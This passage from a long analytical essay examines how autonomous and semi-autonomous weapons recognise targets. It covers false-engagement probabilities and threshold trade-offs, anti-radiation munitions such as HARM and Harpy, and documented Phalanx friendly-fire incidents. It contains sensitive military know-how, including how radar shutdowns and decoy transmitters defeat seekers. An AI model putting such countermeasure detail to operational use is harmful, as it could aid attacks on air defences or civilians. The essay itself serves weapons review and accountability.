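The vehicles the designers removed from the class may make this worse. Jacques points out that when a munition seeks one specific target among others, the others add to the density of false targets. In this example, narrowing the class leaves 0.09 armoured vehicles per km² outside it. If the software mistakes one in ten of them for the rare type, α rises to 0.019 and the correct share falls to 30%. Some of these extra mistakes would be attacks on enemy vehicles that are lawful targets anyway, so a reviewer should count them separately from attacks on civilian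 lorries.

Narrowing therefore improves the correct share only if it reduces α by a larger factor than it reduces the density of recognisable targets. It may well do so, since a radar type that transmits in a way no civilian equipment does, for example, could have almost no lookalikes. But the reviewer has to compare the two reductions in each case.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) analyses the same problem in the tools that US courts use to flag defendants who may commit violence before trial. It measures a classifier by its *likelihood ratio*, the chance that the classifier flags a true case divided by the chance that it flags a false one. The odds that a flag is correct equal this ratio multiplied by the odds that a case was true to begin with. The rule holds for any yes-or-no filter, including a permission check on an AI agent's requests, but the error rates have to come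 from tests of that filter.

The munition in the example recognises 80% of targets and accepts 10% of lookalikes, a ratio of 8. If there are ten lookalikes for every real target, the odds that an attack is correct are 8 × 1/10, or 0.8 to 1, which is the same 44% probability as before. For nine attacks in ten to be correct, the ratio would have to be 90. If the munition still recognised 80% of targets, it would have to accept fewer than one lookalike in a hundred.

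Pollanen also proves that recalibration cannot close such a gap. Recalibrating means rescaling a classifier's scores so that, for instance, 90% of the objects scored at 90% are targets. This makes the scores more accurate as probabilities but leaves the objects in the same order, so no threshold separates targets from lookalikes any better than before. A developer therefore cannot fix a poor result by calibrating the classifier's confidence better.

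Adding conditions to the profile may also help less than it seems. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that checks people against 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person matches with probability 0.5%. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular attributes is about 3 in 10^35. But if the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. A profile that requires "fifteen matching features" could mean either rule, so the reviewer needs to know which one the system uses. The calculation also assumes that the attributes are independent. The features of a vehicle often aren't, since a long vehicle also tends to be heavy and to have a hot engine. An object that matches one feature by chance will therefore match others more often than the calculation predicts.

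### Choosing how strict the match must be

Most recognition software gives each object a score and accepts it if the score passes a threshold. Making the threshold stricter is one way to tighten the profile, but the system usually then misses more targets. The 1993 radar tests measured this trade-off with three filters in sequence. The first picked out bright spots, the second rejected natural clutter by its texture, and the third compared what remained with stored images of the vehicles. False alarms fell from about 30 per km² to 3 and then to 0.3, while detection of camouflaged targets fell from 82% to 75% and then to 70%.

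Even a rate of 0.3 per km² is far too high for a munition that attacks on its own. With recognition and kill probabilities of 0.8, the model gives a success rate of about 4% and a false engagement rate of about 95% over 50 km². Newer sensors and software should do better, but they need to cut that rate thirtyfold to reach even an α of 0.01.

A curve called the *receiver operating characteristic* describes the trade-off. It plots the share of real targets that the software accepts against the share of lookalikes it accepts, as the threshold varies. Kish and colleagues used a simple form of it. If r is the chance of recognising a real target, then

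P(false attack | encounter) = r / (c − (c − 1)r)

where c measures the quality of the sensor and software. At c = 1 the software accepts targets and lookalikes equally often, so it is no better than guessing. A higher c means better discrimination, and slower flight or sharper images can raise it.

Their example has c = 100 and an average of 25 lookalikes in the search area. They calculated the first two settings below, and the third follows from their formulas:

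| Real targets recognised | Lookalikes accepted | Chance of attacking the target | Chance of a false engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 1.3% | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 72% | 2.5% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.38 | 0.61 |

The middle setting gives the best chance of attacking the target. The strictest setting lowers that chance by about five percentage points and the chance of a false engagement by about twelve, which many reviewers would consider a good trade. The loosest setting is worse than the middle one on both counts because, although it recognises more targets, it usually hits a lookalike before it reaches one. A weapon advertised as having 90% recognition may therefore be worse than one advertised as having 72%.

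*Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) plots the best achievable chance of attacking the target against the chance of a false engagement, a curve it calls the *weapon operating characteristic*. With a fixed threshold and the same inputs, the curve peaks at a false engagement chance of 0.32. Loosening the threshold further adds false engagements without any military benefit. Below 0.32, choosing a threshold is a matter of judgement, and the curve shows how much each level of caution reduces the chance of attacking the target.

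The best threshold also depends on how common targets are. In another of Kish and colleagues' examples, with about five targets and fifty lookalikes in the area, the munition does best when it recognises only 51% of the targets it meets. Missing one is acceptable because the munition will probably meet another.

The paper also lets the threshold change during the flight. If nothing limits false engagements, the best schedule relaxes the threshold towards the end, because a munition that finishes its search without attacking is wasted. The paper calls this a "go for broke" tactic. In the single-target example, varying the threshold improved the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4% over the best fixed setting. A reviewer could reasonably reject a varying threshold because the gain is so small and the threshold would be loosest over whatever lay at the end of the munition's route.

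The gain was larger when the operator knew roughly where the target was but the munition searched far beyond that area. In that example, a munition with a fixed threshold could keep the chance of a false engagement to 0.20 only by recognising fewer than 6% of real targets. A munition that switched off its sensor after searching the likely area did much better.

### Testing the assumptions

Jacques compared the formulas with simulated searches and found differences of less than 6%. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but weaker evidence about real battlefields, because the simulation relied on much the same assumptions as the formulas. Rosario describes a small physical test at the same school, in which a remote-controlled car with a camera searched for coloured shapes. The test reproduced the theory's results, but coloured shapes are very different from vehicles in a town.

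#### Independence

Errors tend to repeat, because whatever makes one munition mistake a tractor for a launcher will probably cause the next one to make the same mistake. In Jacques's example with three kinds of lookalike, a munition accepts an unknown lookalike 10% of the time. If another munition has already accepted the same object, the figure rises to 14.5%, because the object is probably of a more deceptive kind.

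This weakens the case for requiring two munitions to agree before either attacks. If their errors were independent, both would accept a given lookalike 1% of the time. With this mix of lookalikes, both accept it 1.45% of the time, and the rate could be higher for two munitions approaching from the same direction. Agreement can still help. Assuming independent errors, Jacques found that requiring it raised the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.49 when α was 0.05 and the recognition and kill probabilities were both 0.8. When α was 0.005, it lowered the chance of success slightly, from 0.72 to 0.70, because a second check also rejects some real targets.

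#### Random placement

Parked lorries cluster in depots, and an opponent puts decoys where they will be most effective. Schulz (2003), in *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory*, derived formulas for six arrangements of targets and lookalikes, including fixed numbers of each and clusters around a point. These can replace the simpler formula when a reviewer knows something about the layout, but they still assume that nothing moves.

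The decoy calculation allowed the number of decoys to vary around an average of ten. Fixing the number at exactly ten changes the chance of a false engagement only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.87. The position of the decoys matters far more. If the munition has to pass all ten before it reaches the target, and accepts each with probability one half, its chance of getting past them is 1 in 1,024.

#### A known density

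The number of lookalikes is often the least certain input. Rosario advises overestimating it when choosing the threshold, so that the chance of a false engagement stays below the agreed limit. An underestimate would put the chance above the limit. At the strictest setting in the table above, the chance is 0.20 with 25 lookalikes in the area, but 0.35 if there are really 50.

Averaging α can also conceal a high risk in some areas. Suppose α is equally likely to be zero or 0.02 in the 50 km² area, and recognition is again 0.8. The average is still 0.01, but the chance of a false engagement is zero or 0.42, depending on which area the commander has chosen. A reviewer should therefore calculate the result for the worst plausible area as well as the average one.

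Testers must search a large area to show that α is low. The 1993 figure of 0.3 false alarms per km² came from only 5 km² of clutter, so it rests on one or two objects. Under the model, the probability that a sensor makes no false acceptances while searching an area X is e^(−αX). To be 95% confident that α is below 0.01 per km², testers need that probability to be no more than 5% at α = 0.01, which requires searching about 300 km² without a false acceptance. The result applies only to ground with a similar mix of lookalikes, so a test in the desert would not support using the munition near a motorway.

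## Recognising a target by its radio emissions: anti-radiation munitions

A munition that recognises radars by their transmissions should meet far fewer lookalikes than one that recognises vehicles by their shape, because lorries and tractors do not emit radar pulses. The density of lookalikes, η, is therefore low even before the software rejects any. This makes anti-radiation munitions one of the best cases for a narrow target class. Their main weaknesses are that the enemy decides when a radar transmits and that a reviewer needs facts the signal alone does not provide.

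A radar finds aircraft by sending out pulses of radio energy and timing the echoes. The pulse weakens on the way out and the echo weakens again on the way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. A receiver on the aircraft picks up the pulse after only the outward trip, so the strength of that signal falls with the square of the distance. An aircraft can therefore usually detect a radar before the radar detects the aircraft, and a missile can follow the signal to its source.

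### How a receiver matches a signal

A typical receiver works in four steps:

1. It measures each pulse's frequency, length, direction and time of arrival.
2. It sorts the pulses, since several radars may be transmitting at once. Pulses with a similar frequency and direction probably come from the same radar, and the gaps between them give that radar's pulse interval.
3. It compares these values with a library that lists the ranges each known type of radar uses.
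4. If the values fall within the ranges for one type, it labels the signal as that type. The label may appear on a pilot's display or, in an autonomous munition, start an attack.

Pulse length and interval help identify a radar because they depend on its job. A simple radar waits for the echo of one pulse before it sends the next. Radio waves can travel to an object 150 km away and back in a millisecond, so a radar that sends a pulse every millisecond can measure distances up to 150 km. Radars that watch for distant aircraft therefore tend to use longer intervals than radars that guide missiles. A pulse lasting one microsecond lets a radar separate objects about 150 metres apart.

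Suppose a library entry covers frequencies of 5.0 to 5.1 gigahertz, pulses of 0.4 to 0.6 microseconds and intervals between pulses of 300 to 350 microseconds. A weather radar at 5.6 gigahertz that sends a two-microsecond pulse every 1,500 microseconds falls outside all three ranges. But a civilian radar that does a similar job to a military one may have a similar pulse length and interval, so matches on those two measures are not independent evidence.

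The library also has to be up to date. Computers on US aircraft sort emissions by known radar frequencies and characteristics, using data from specialised aircraft such as the RC-135U Combat Sent (The Aviationist, 2026). An opponent can change a radar's settings or keep some settings unused until wartime. Benjamin Lambeth's RAND study of the 1999 Kosovo air war quotes a US general's complaint that the Air Force by then practised reprogramming its radar-warning receivers only at the national level. If the library is out of date, the receiver may miss real targets. Widening the ranges to catch unfamiliar settings also makes the receiver accept more radars of other types.

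### A missile for one radar and a munition for any radar

A HARM crew usually chooses a particular radar to attack, whereas a Harpy crew chooses only an area and a library of signals. A pod called the HARM Targeting System helps US F-16 crews pick out missile sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 1999 the pod covered only the 180 degrees ahead of the aircraft, so F-16s flew in groups of four, with a pair watching the threat area from each side.

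The crew still needs a homing missile, because a one-degree error in measuring direction puts a radar 50 km away about 870 metres from its true position, much too far for the HARM's 145-pound warhead to damage it. The seeker corrects the error by following the radar's signal during the flight, which lasts about 80 seconds at twice the speed of sound.

Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) compiles public information on 24 loitering munitions, including how long the Harpy can fly and what it does when a radar switches off.

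| | HARM fired at a located radar | Harpy sent to search |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the radar | The crew, before launch | The munition, after launch |
| Time in the air | Usually a minute or two | Up to nine hours, according to its maker |
| Signals that can start or redirect an attack | Mainly the chosen radar's, but possibly another near its line of flight | Any in the library, from anywhere in the area |
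| If the radar switches off | An older missile may fly on and land elsewhere | It breaks off and resumes its search |

The nine-hour figure is uncertain, since a comparison that Sari cites gives 2.5 hours. Either time is long enough for radars that were silent at launch to start transmitting, including ones the operator did not know about.

Crews can also use a HARM more like a Harpy. Well over half of the HARMs fired in the Kosovo war were what Lambeth calls pre-emptive shots, in which the crew fires towards a place where they expect a radar, so that the missile is already on its way if the radar starts transmitting. The crew has chosen a place and a likely target, but the signal the missile follows may appear only after launch. A reviewer should therefore ask how crews will fire the missile as well as how it works.

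### What the signal shows and what it leaves out

A radar signal is unusually good evidence that an object belongs to the target class. The signal stops when the radar is destroyed, unlike a tank's shape, which may remain after the tank is wrecked. It also comes from the activity that makes the radar dangerous, since a radar must transmit to track an aircraft by echoes. Engineers can test how well the receiver recognises these signals by playing it thousands of recordings in a laboratory, which is much easier than photographing a vehicle in every kind of weather.

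Few civilian objects resemble these targets, but airports, weather services and ships all use radar. Most of these radars are in known places or use known frequencies, so a planner can list many of them in advance. However, ships move, and some armed forces use commercial radars.

The signal does not show who owns the radar, which matters when both sides use the same model, as Russia and Ukraine do with the S-300 air-defence system.

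Even an enemy radar may be off limits for reasons no receiver can detect. During the Kosovo war, some of the early-warning radars that caused NATO the most trouble were in Montenegro, a Yugoslav republic whose leaders had distanced themselves from the war. Lambeth reports that NATO's air commanders could never get political clearance to attack them. A crew can obey such a restriction by choosing a different target, but a searching munition would attack those radars unless someone had excluded them from its search area.

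The signal also does not show what is next to the antenna. A radar in a field and one in a hospital car park can transmit identical pulses. This was a practical concern for NATO crews in 1999, because many of the pre-emptive shots were in the immediate area of Belgrade.

Anti-radiation missiles are sometimes fired when there is no radar to hit. On 2 November 1996, a US F-16 pilot patrolling southern Iraq fired a HARM after the aircraft's instruments indicated that a radar was illuminating it. *Warning Gear Triggers Missile Strikes*, a US military news report published by DVIDS, quotes Pentagon spokesmen as saying that later analysis did not support this. The Los Angeles Times' *Radar Didn't Target Pilot Who Fired Missile in Iraq* adds that the pilot had followed the rules of engagement. Those rules relied on the instruments, so a false reading was enough to justify a launch.

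### When the radars switch off

The simplest way to defeat an anti-radiation munition is to stop transmitting, and US experience in two wars shows how much this can achieve.

In the 1991 Gulf War, US-led forces tricked Iraqi crews into turning on their radars, then attacked the radars. They detected nearly 100 radar emissions in the first four hours and fired more than 500 HARMs in the first day. By the sixth day, Iraqi air-defence emissions had fallen by 95%. Lambeth notes that the attackers then used bombs and other missiles to destroy the equipment that was not emitting.

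Serbian crews were more careful from the start. They scattered their mobile missile batteries before the first strikes, and a US commander said the crews would transmit for 20 seconds and then shut down. A HARM covers about 12 km in that time, so a missile fired from farther away when the radar came on would still be in flight when the signal stopped. Radars in the north also sent aircraft tracks by buried cable to batteries in the south, so those batteries could keep their own radars off for longer.

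NATO fired at least 743 HARMs at a narrow class of targets in 78 days. In the final week, its spokesmen could confirm the destruction of only three of about 25 known batteries of the SA-6, a mobile Soviet-designed missile system that was an important part of that class. These figures do not give a hit rate, because NATO also bombed the batteries and fired HARMs at other radars.

The HARMs still had an effect. A radar that stays off for fear of a HARM cannot guide a missile, so a HARM that hits nothing may still protect an aircraft. Serbian forces reportedly fired more than 800 surface-to-air missiles and shot down two aircraft. Lambeth says that most of the missiles from fixed sites flew without radar guidance, and he credits jamming, towed decoys and evasive tactics for the low losses. Late in the Gulf War, according to a pilot's account in Air & Space Magazine's *Above & Beyond*, crews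 sometimes said "Magnum", the code word for a HARM launch, over the radio without firing, and Iraqi operators who were listening would quickly shut down their radars.

A miss of this kind mainly hurts the attacker. Because the Serbian missiles survived, NATO had to fly more missions against air defences and keep surveillance aircraft farther away. A reviewer should count such misses separately from false engagements, because a weapon that misses this way nine times in ten may be a poor purchase without being especially dangerous to civilians.

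But a missile that loses its target's signal may hit something else. On 28 April 1999, a NATO aircraft fired a HARM at a Yugoslav radar that had locked on to it near the Bulgarian border. The radar then shut down, and the missile destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria's capital. NATO's spokesman confirmed this in CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* reported that the house was empty and quoted speculation by analysts that Yugoslav forces had provoked the shot near the border and then shut the radar down on purpose. A British minister later told Parliament that five NATO missiles had landed in Bulgaria by mistake, injuring no one, but she did not say how many were HARMs (Hansard, 1999).

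The house in Sofia matched no target profile, so the strike was a miss that damaged a third party's property, not a false engagement. Tests of anti-radiation missiles should therefore record where the missile lands if the radar shuts down, as well as whether it hits the radar.

Designers have two main remedies for losing the radar's signal, and each leaves the reviewer with a new risk to assess. Modern HARM variants can steer to coordinates by inertial and satellite navigation, according to a description reproduced by The Aviationist. A missile that uses this to continue to the radar's last known position is less likely to stray into another country, but it attacks without a live signal to confirm that the radar is still there. The Harpy breaks off and resumes searching, which avoids attacking without a signal but gives it more time to find something else.

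That extra time matters because when enemy radars go silent, a larger share of the remaining signals comes from other radars. Suppose an area holds ten enemy radars and two friendly or civilian ones that resemble them. The munition recognises 80% of the enemy radars it detects and mistakes 10% of the others for enemy radars. If all twelve transmit equally often, about 98% of its attacks will be on enemy radars. If the enemy then cuts its transmissions by 95%, as Iraq did in 1991, and the other two radars don't change theirs, the share falls to 67%. Only the 95% is a real figure, but the effect is general. Switching off a radar that a crew has chosen as the target mainly makes the munition miss, but when the munition is searching for its own target, switching off also increases the share of the remaining attacks that are on the wrong radars.

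### Decoy transmitters

A defender can also divert the munition with a decoy transmitter, which copies the radar's frequency, pulse length and pulse interval and can keep transmitting after the radar has gone silent. A precise library entry does little to prevent this, because the defender owns the radar and can copy its signal exactly. The decoy does not have to look like a radar or track aircraft, and it can cost much less.

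Decoys can also work while the radar is still on. A simple seeker that receives the same signal from two places steers towards a point between them until it is close enough to tell them apart. If a decoy is 200 metres from the radar and the seeker can separate two signals only when they are at least 20 degrees apart, the seeker will not distinguish them until it is about 570 metres away. At twice the speed of sound, it then has less than a second to correct an error of 100 metres.

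A successful decoy usually wastes the munition, but it also lets the defender choose where the munition explodes. The defender could even place the decoy beside a building full of civilians, though that would be unlawful.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

The clearest documented attack on a friendly radar happened during the US-led invasion of Iraq. On 24 March 2003, the radar of a US Patriot missile battery locked on to a US F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, which hit the radar. Fox News reported that, according to US Central Command, the missile had damaged the radar and no Americans were hurt. An official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said the crew escaped injury because the radar was some distance from the main battery.

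The people on the ground did not realise what had hit them. Robert Riggs, a television reporter with the unit, saw everything turn to white light. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) quotes him as saying they all thought it was an Iraqi mortar attack.

The pilot had reason to fear the lock-on because a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado the day before, killing both crew members. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking the aircraft but may have thought the radar was Iraqi. Coyle thought the pilot did the right thing. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, likewise described the battery as "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

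Other pilots were less apologetic. Trench Art, a website that covers military affairs, draws on a later book by Lambeth in which aircrews say Patriot radars locked on to them so often that some took evasive action and made frantic radio calls. One F-16 pilot said of the damaged battery that "from our perspective they're now down one radar". The Air Force maintained that the pilot who fired had not known the radar was American.

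The missile worked as designed, homing on an air-defence radar that was transmitting and tracking an aircraft. The radar met every criterion of the target class except being an enemy's. Iraq had no Patriots, so the pilot might have recognised the radar as friendly if the receiver had correctly labelled it as a Patriot. The board's full report is classified, and the public summary does not include how the F-16's equipment labelled the signal. The label may have been wrong or missing, or the pilot may have fired in response to the lock-on before identifying the radar. A better signal library would help with a wrong label, but a pilot with seconds to respond also needs a rule about when to fire.

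Many friendly radars were also at risk, as the board counted up to 40 US Patriot fire units and 22 from other countries in the campaign. It found that the links for sharing information between air-defence systems were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone". A planner could in theory give every aircraft a list of friendly radars to avoid, but the list would need updating as the batteries advanced with the army. A searching munition that lacked this information would have no pilot to question the match.

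A better-known but less reliable story is that a HARM hit the tail of a US B-52 bomber during the 1991 Gulf War. The War Zone's *The Time A F-4G Wild Weasel's Anti-Radiation Missile Blew Apart A B-52's Tail* says that the crew of an F-4G, an aircraft that hunted radars, probably fired at a real threat and that the missile then locked on to the bomber's tail-gun radar. Others blame the bomber's missile-warning radar, or say that the F-4G crew mistook one of these radars for a target. According to We Are The Mighty, a military entertainment site, the only definite conclusion was that ground fire was very unlikely to have caused the damage. If the usual story is true, a missile fired at one radar can switch to another in flight, but the evidence is too weak to estimate how often that happens.

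### Harpy-type munitions in combat

Much less is known about how searching munitions behave in war. The Harpy dates from the 1980s, and Watts and Bode list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users. But Bode and Watts (2023) note in a companion study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded weapons like the Harpy in an autonomous mode. There may have been few or no autonomous attacks, so the absence of well-known accidents is poor evidence that the narrow target class works.

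The better-documented cases involve the Harop, a related munition with cameras. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, says an operator selects the target on a video image and can call off the attack. Some analysts say it can also home on radars by itself. Azerbaijan reportedly used Harops against Armenian forces in 2016, and an Armenian defence spokesman said one hit a bus carrying military volunteers, killing seven. Azerbaijan also used them to destroy air-defence systems in its 2020 war with Armenia.

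In May 2025, Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops launched by India, while India said it had attacked Pakistani air-defence radars and put a system at Lahore out of action. Neither statement established whether an operator or the munition had chosen each target.

The available evidence suggests that crews fired the anti-radiation missiles used in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The Aviationist examined a photograph of a US F-16 with a small HARM silhouette painted below the cockpit and concluded that the aircraft had probably destroyed an Iranian air-defence site. The photograph does not show when the attack took place or how the crew identified the radar.

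More searching munitions may be coming into service. Taiwan planned to have 104 Chien Hsiang munitions by 2025. They closely resemble the Harpy, and their developer says they can loiter after losing a signal in case the radar comes back on. Analysts think the Chien Hsiang could attack without direct human supervision, but Watts and Bode treat this only as a possibility.

The newer Mini Harpy combines a radio seeker with a camera. The seeker can point the camera at the source of a signal so that an operator sees it before approving the attack. The operator could then notice a house next to the antenna or a decoy that looks nothing like a radar, if the video link works and there is enough time. However, the camera also lets the operator attack vehicles and other objects that emit no radio signals. The evidence that few civilian objects emit radar-like signals does not apply to those attacks,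 so a reviewer has to assess them as a separate target class.

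## Recognising a target by its motion: close-in weapons

An anti-radiation munition needs its target to transmit, but an incoming missile may not, so a ship's last line of defence recognises the missile by its motion. This test works well at sea because few things fly straight towards a warship at 250 metres per second. Most of the exceptions are objects that friendly forces put there, such as aircraft, practice targets and countermeasures. The best-known accidents with the US Navy's Phalanx gun all involved such objects.

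### One engagement from search to ceasefire

The Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, two radars and a computer in one mounting. It needs little from the rest of the ship beyond electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working after damage elsewhere. According to GulfLINK, a Pentagon website about the 1991 Gulf War, the mounting does jobs that usually require separate systems, from searching for targets to ceasing fire.

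An engagement begins with the search radar, which measures the direction, range, speed, heading and height of objects around the ship. The computer compares these measurements with the target profile and discards whatever does not match. If several objects match, it generally gives priority to the most imminent threat. The mounting turns towards that object, and at a range of about 8 km the second radar takes over. It covers a much smaller patch of sky but measures position far more precisely. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, this radar also aims the gun.

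At about 2 km the gun either fires automatically or signals an operator to fire. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives its rate of fire as 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. The tracking radar follows both the bullets and the target, and the computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim. The computer then works out from the radar data whether the gun has destroyed the target, and stops the gun if it has.

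### Speed, heading and closing path

According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, an object fits the Phalanx's profile only if it is getting closer, its predicted path hits the ship, and its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit.

A little geometry shows how these conditions work together. Suppose an object is at distance R, moving at speed v, and its heading is an angle θ away from the direct line to the ship. It closes at a speed of v cos θ and, if it flies straight on, will pass the ship at a distance of R sin θ. In simplified form, it matches the profile if

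v cos θ > 0, R sin θ < d, and v_min < v < v_max

where d is how close the predicted path must come. An object 5 km away whose heading is 2 degrees off will pass about 175 metres from the ship. At 10 degrees off, it will pass almost 900 metres away.

A missile can turn, so some published descriptions say that the computer also checks whether an object heading elsewhere could still manoeuvre to hit the ship. That rule makes the match set much larger, because it includes aircraft that are merely flying past. A reviewer should find out which rule the software uses, since both fit the description "only fires at incoming objects".

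None of these conditions shows what the object is or whose it is. Longer-range missile defences often include an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) system, which sends a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that IFF is uncommon on close-in weapons. IFF can also only confirm that an aircraft is friendly, because one that does not answer may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken radio.

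The crew can adjust the speed limits. A jet landing on an aircraft carrier flies at roughly 70 metres per second, so a lower limit of 150 metres per second would exclude it and every helicopter but still include an ordinary anti-ship missile. That limit would not exclude a friendly fighter at cruising speed, so the crew also depends on knowing where friendly aircraft are. Air-defence crews generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft into their systems during operations and use them to mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

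The Phalanx's target class has also grown. Since 1999, upgrades have added an infrared camera and a mode for attacking small boats, helicopters, slow aircraft and drones. Motion is a much weaker test for these targets. A propeller-driven attack drone may fly at about 50 metres per second, slower than the landing jet, so a crew that lowers the speed limit to include drones also includes helicopters and light aircraft. Somebody then has to check the camera image, which takes time.

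### The time available for a decision

Air-defence systems have two firing modes. In one, an operator must approve each attack. In the other, the system fires by itself within set parameters while an operator watches and can stop it. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in weapons normally use the second mode, because these weapons are the last defence. But Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a UK parliamentary inquiry, cautions that open sources are generally not enough to verify an operator's actual role in authorising a strike.

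Crews use automatic mode because anti-ship missiles move so fast. Military Machine, a website about military equipment, puts the speed of common ones such as the Exocet and Harpoon at 500 to 600 miles per hour. At 600 mph, a missile covers 268 metres a second. Some Russian missiles fly at twice the speed of sound, or about 680 metres a second.

| Part of the missile's flight | At 268 m/s | At 680 m/s |
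|---|---|---|
| From 8 km, where tracking starts, to 2 km, where the gun can fire | 22 seconds | 9 seconds |
| From 2 km to the ship | 7.5 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

The gun cannot use all of the time in the bottom row. Its bullets take a second or two to arrive, and it has to break up the missile far enough away that the wreckage does not hit the ship. Suppose the bullets average 900 metres a second and the missile must be in pieces by the time it is 500 metres away. If the gun opens fire when the slower missile is 2 km away, the first bullets meet it about 1.5 km from the ship, and the gun has 3.9 seconds of useful fire. If an operator takes three seconds to approve the attack, only 0.9 seconds are left. Against the faster missile, the gun has 0.9 seconds of useful fire with no delay, and with a three-second delay the missile hits the ship before the gun fires.

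A human can still make the decision in some cases. Against a single slow missile, an operator has 22 seconds from the start of tracking. That is long enough to stop an attack on a friendly aircraft the operator already knows about, but hardly long enough to identify an unknown object. If the missile is faster or detected late, or if several arrive at once, the operator does not have even that long.

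The crew's main decision is therefore when to switch the gun to automatic, and leaving automatic mode off can be far worse than a false engagement. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The Stark's Phalanx was on standby and did not fire, and 37 sailors died. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* called the inquiry's focus on the gun "obvious".

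### USS Jarrett and the chaff cloud

On 25 February 1991 the US battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces on the Kuwaiti coast, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. Missouri released *chaff*, a cloud of reflective strips meant to confuse a missile's radar. Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the cloud. Some of the bullets hit Missouri, four by the estimate of the battleship's former executive officer. One went through a thin bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

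The official account, GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, places this during an engagement in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* (Parken, 2023) separates the two events by several hours. In Parken's account, Gloucester shot down the missile before dawn, and the Jarrett did not fire because the missile was out of its gun's range. Missouri's crew switched the ship's four Phalanxes from standby to automatic, but none of them fired either.

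The chaff incident came in the afternoon, after a false alarm. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned that a missile was probably on its way. Missouri released chaff, which fell between the two American ships. If Parken is right, no missile was in the air when the Jarrett's gun fired.

Missouri's crew released the chaff to spoof an Iraqi missile, not the Phalanx, but chaff reflects friendly radar just as well. Crews release it when they expect an attack, which is also when nearby ships have their guns on automatic. There are therefore more false targets when the guns are most likely to fire by themselves. A test with one ship and one missile would not reveal this problem.

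It is unclear how the chaff matched the profile. A chaff cloud soon slows to about the speed of the wind, perhaps 10 metres per second, so a minimum speed suited to missiles should exclude it. GulfLINK says that the gun "malfunctioned" but does not explain how. A narrower profile would have prevented the accident if the crew had set the minimum speed too low, but might have made no difference if the radar or computer mismeasured the cloud's speed.

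Missouri's position also contributed, because the battleship did not match the profile but was behind something that apparently did. The gun's bullets can travel about 5.5 km, well past its effective range of about 1.5 km. A block on firing in Missouri's direction would have protected the battleship whatever object triggered the gun, but it would also have stopped the Jarrett's gun from firing at a real missile coming from that side.

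### Yugiri and the aircraft towing the target

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at with its Phalanx gun. The gun shot down the A-6 instead. Both crew members ejected, and the destroyer's boat picked them up within minutes.

The Japanese investigation blamed human error, as The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported, although a mechanical failure was suspected at first. The gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain failed to notice the mistake.

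A tighter motion profile would not have helped. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the A-6 was flying at 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second. The target it was towing had to travel at the same speed and in nearly the same direction, so any speed limit that included the target would also have included the aircraft. The exercise relied on the crew to identify the aircraft first, then find the target behind it and fire at that.

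How hard this was depends on the length of the cable, which officials disagreed about. US officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was only 100 metres long. At 340 knots, the target would have been 23 seconds behind the aircraft on the longer cable, but just over half a second behind on the shorter one, enough time for the gun to fire about 25 rounds. If the cable was the longer one, the officer's mistake looks like haste. If it was 100 metres long, the exercise left almost no room for error, and whoever planned it shares the blame.

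The accident also shows the risk of relying on human approval. The officer who gave the order to fire could have prevented the attack, but had not checked the one fact the gun could not measure. An IFF check might have caught the error, because a Navy aircraft would normally answer the challenge and a towed target would not. Later versions of the Phalanx also have cameras that let an operator see what the gun is pointing at, and in an exercise there is time to look.

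### USS Iwo Jima and the falling drone

The accident that killed someone on another ship has the least public documentation. On 11 October 1989 the amphibious ships USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima were exercising in the Atlantic, about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. The Navy said that objects fired from the El Paso's Phalanx struck two people aboard the Iwo Jima. One of them, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, the ship's navigator, died.

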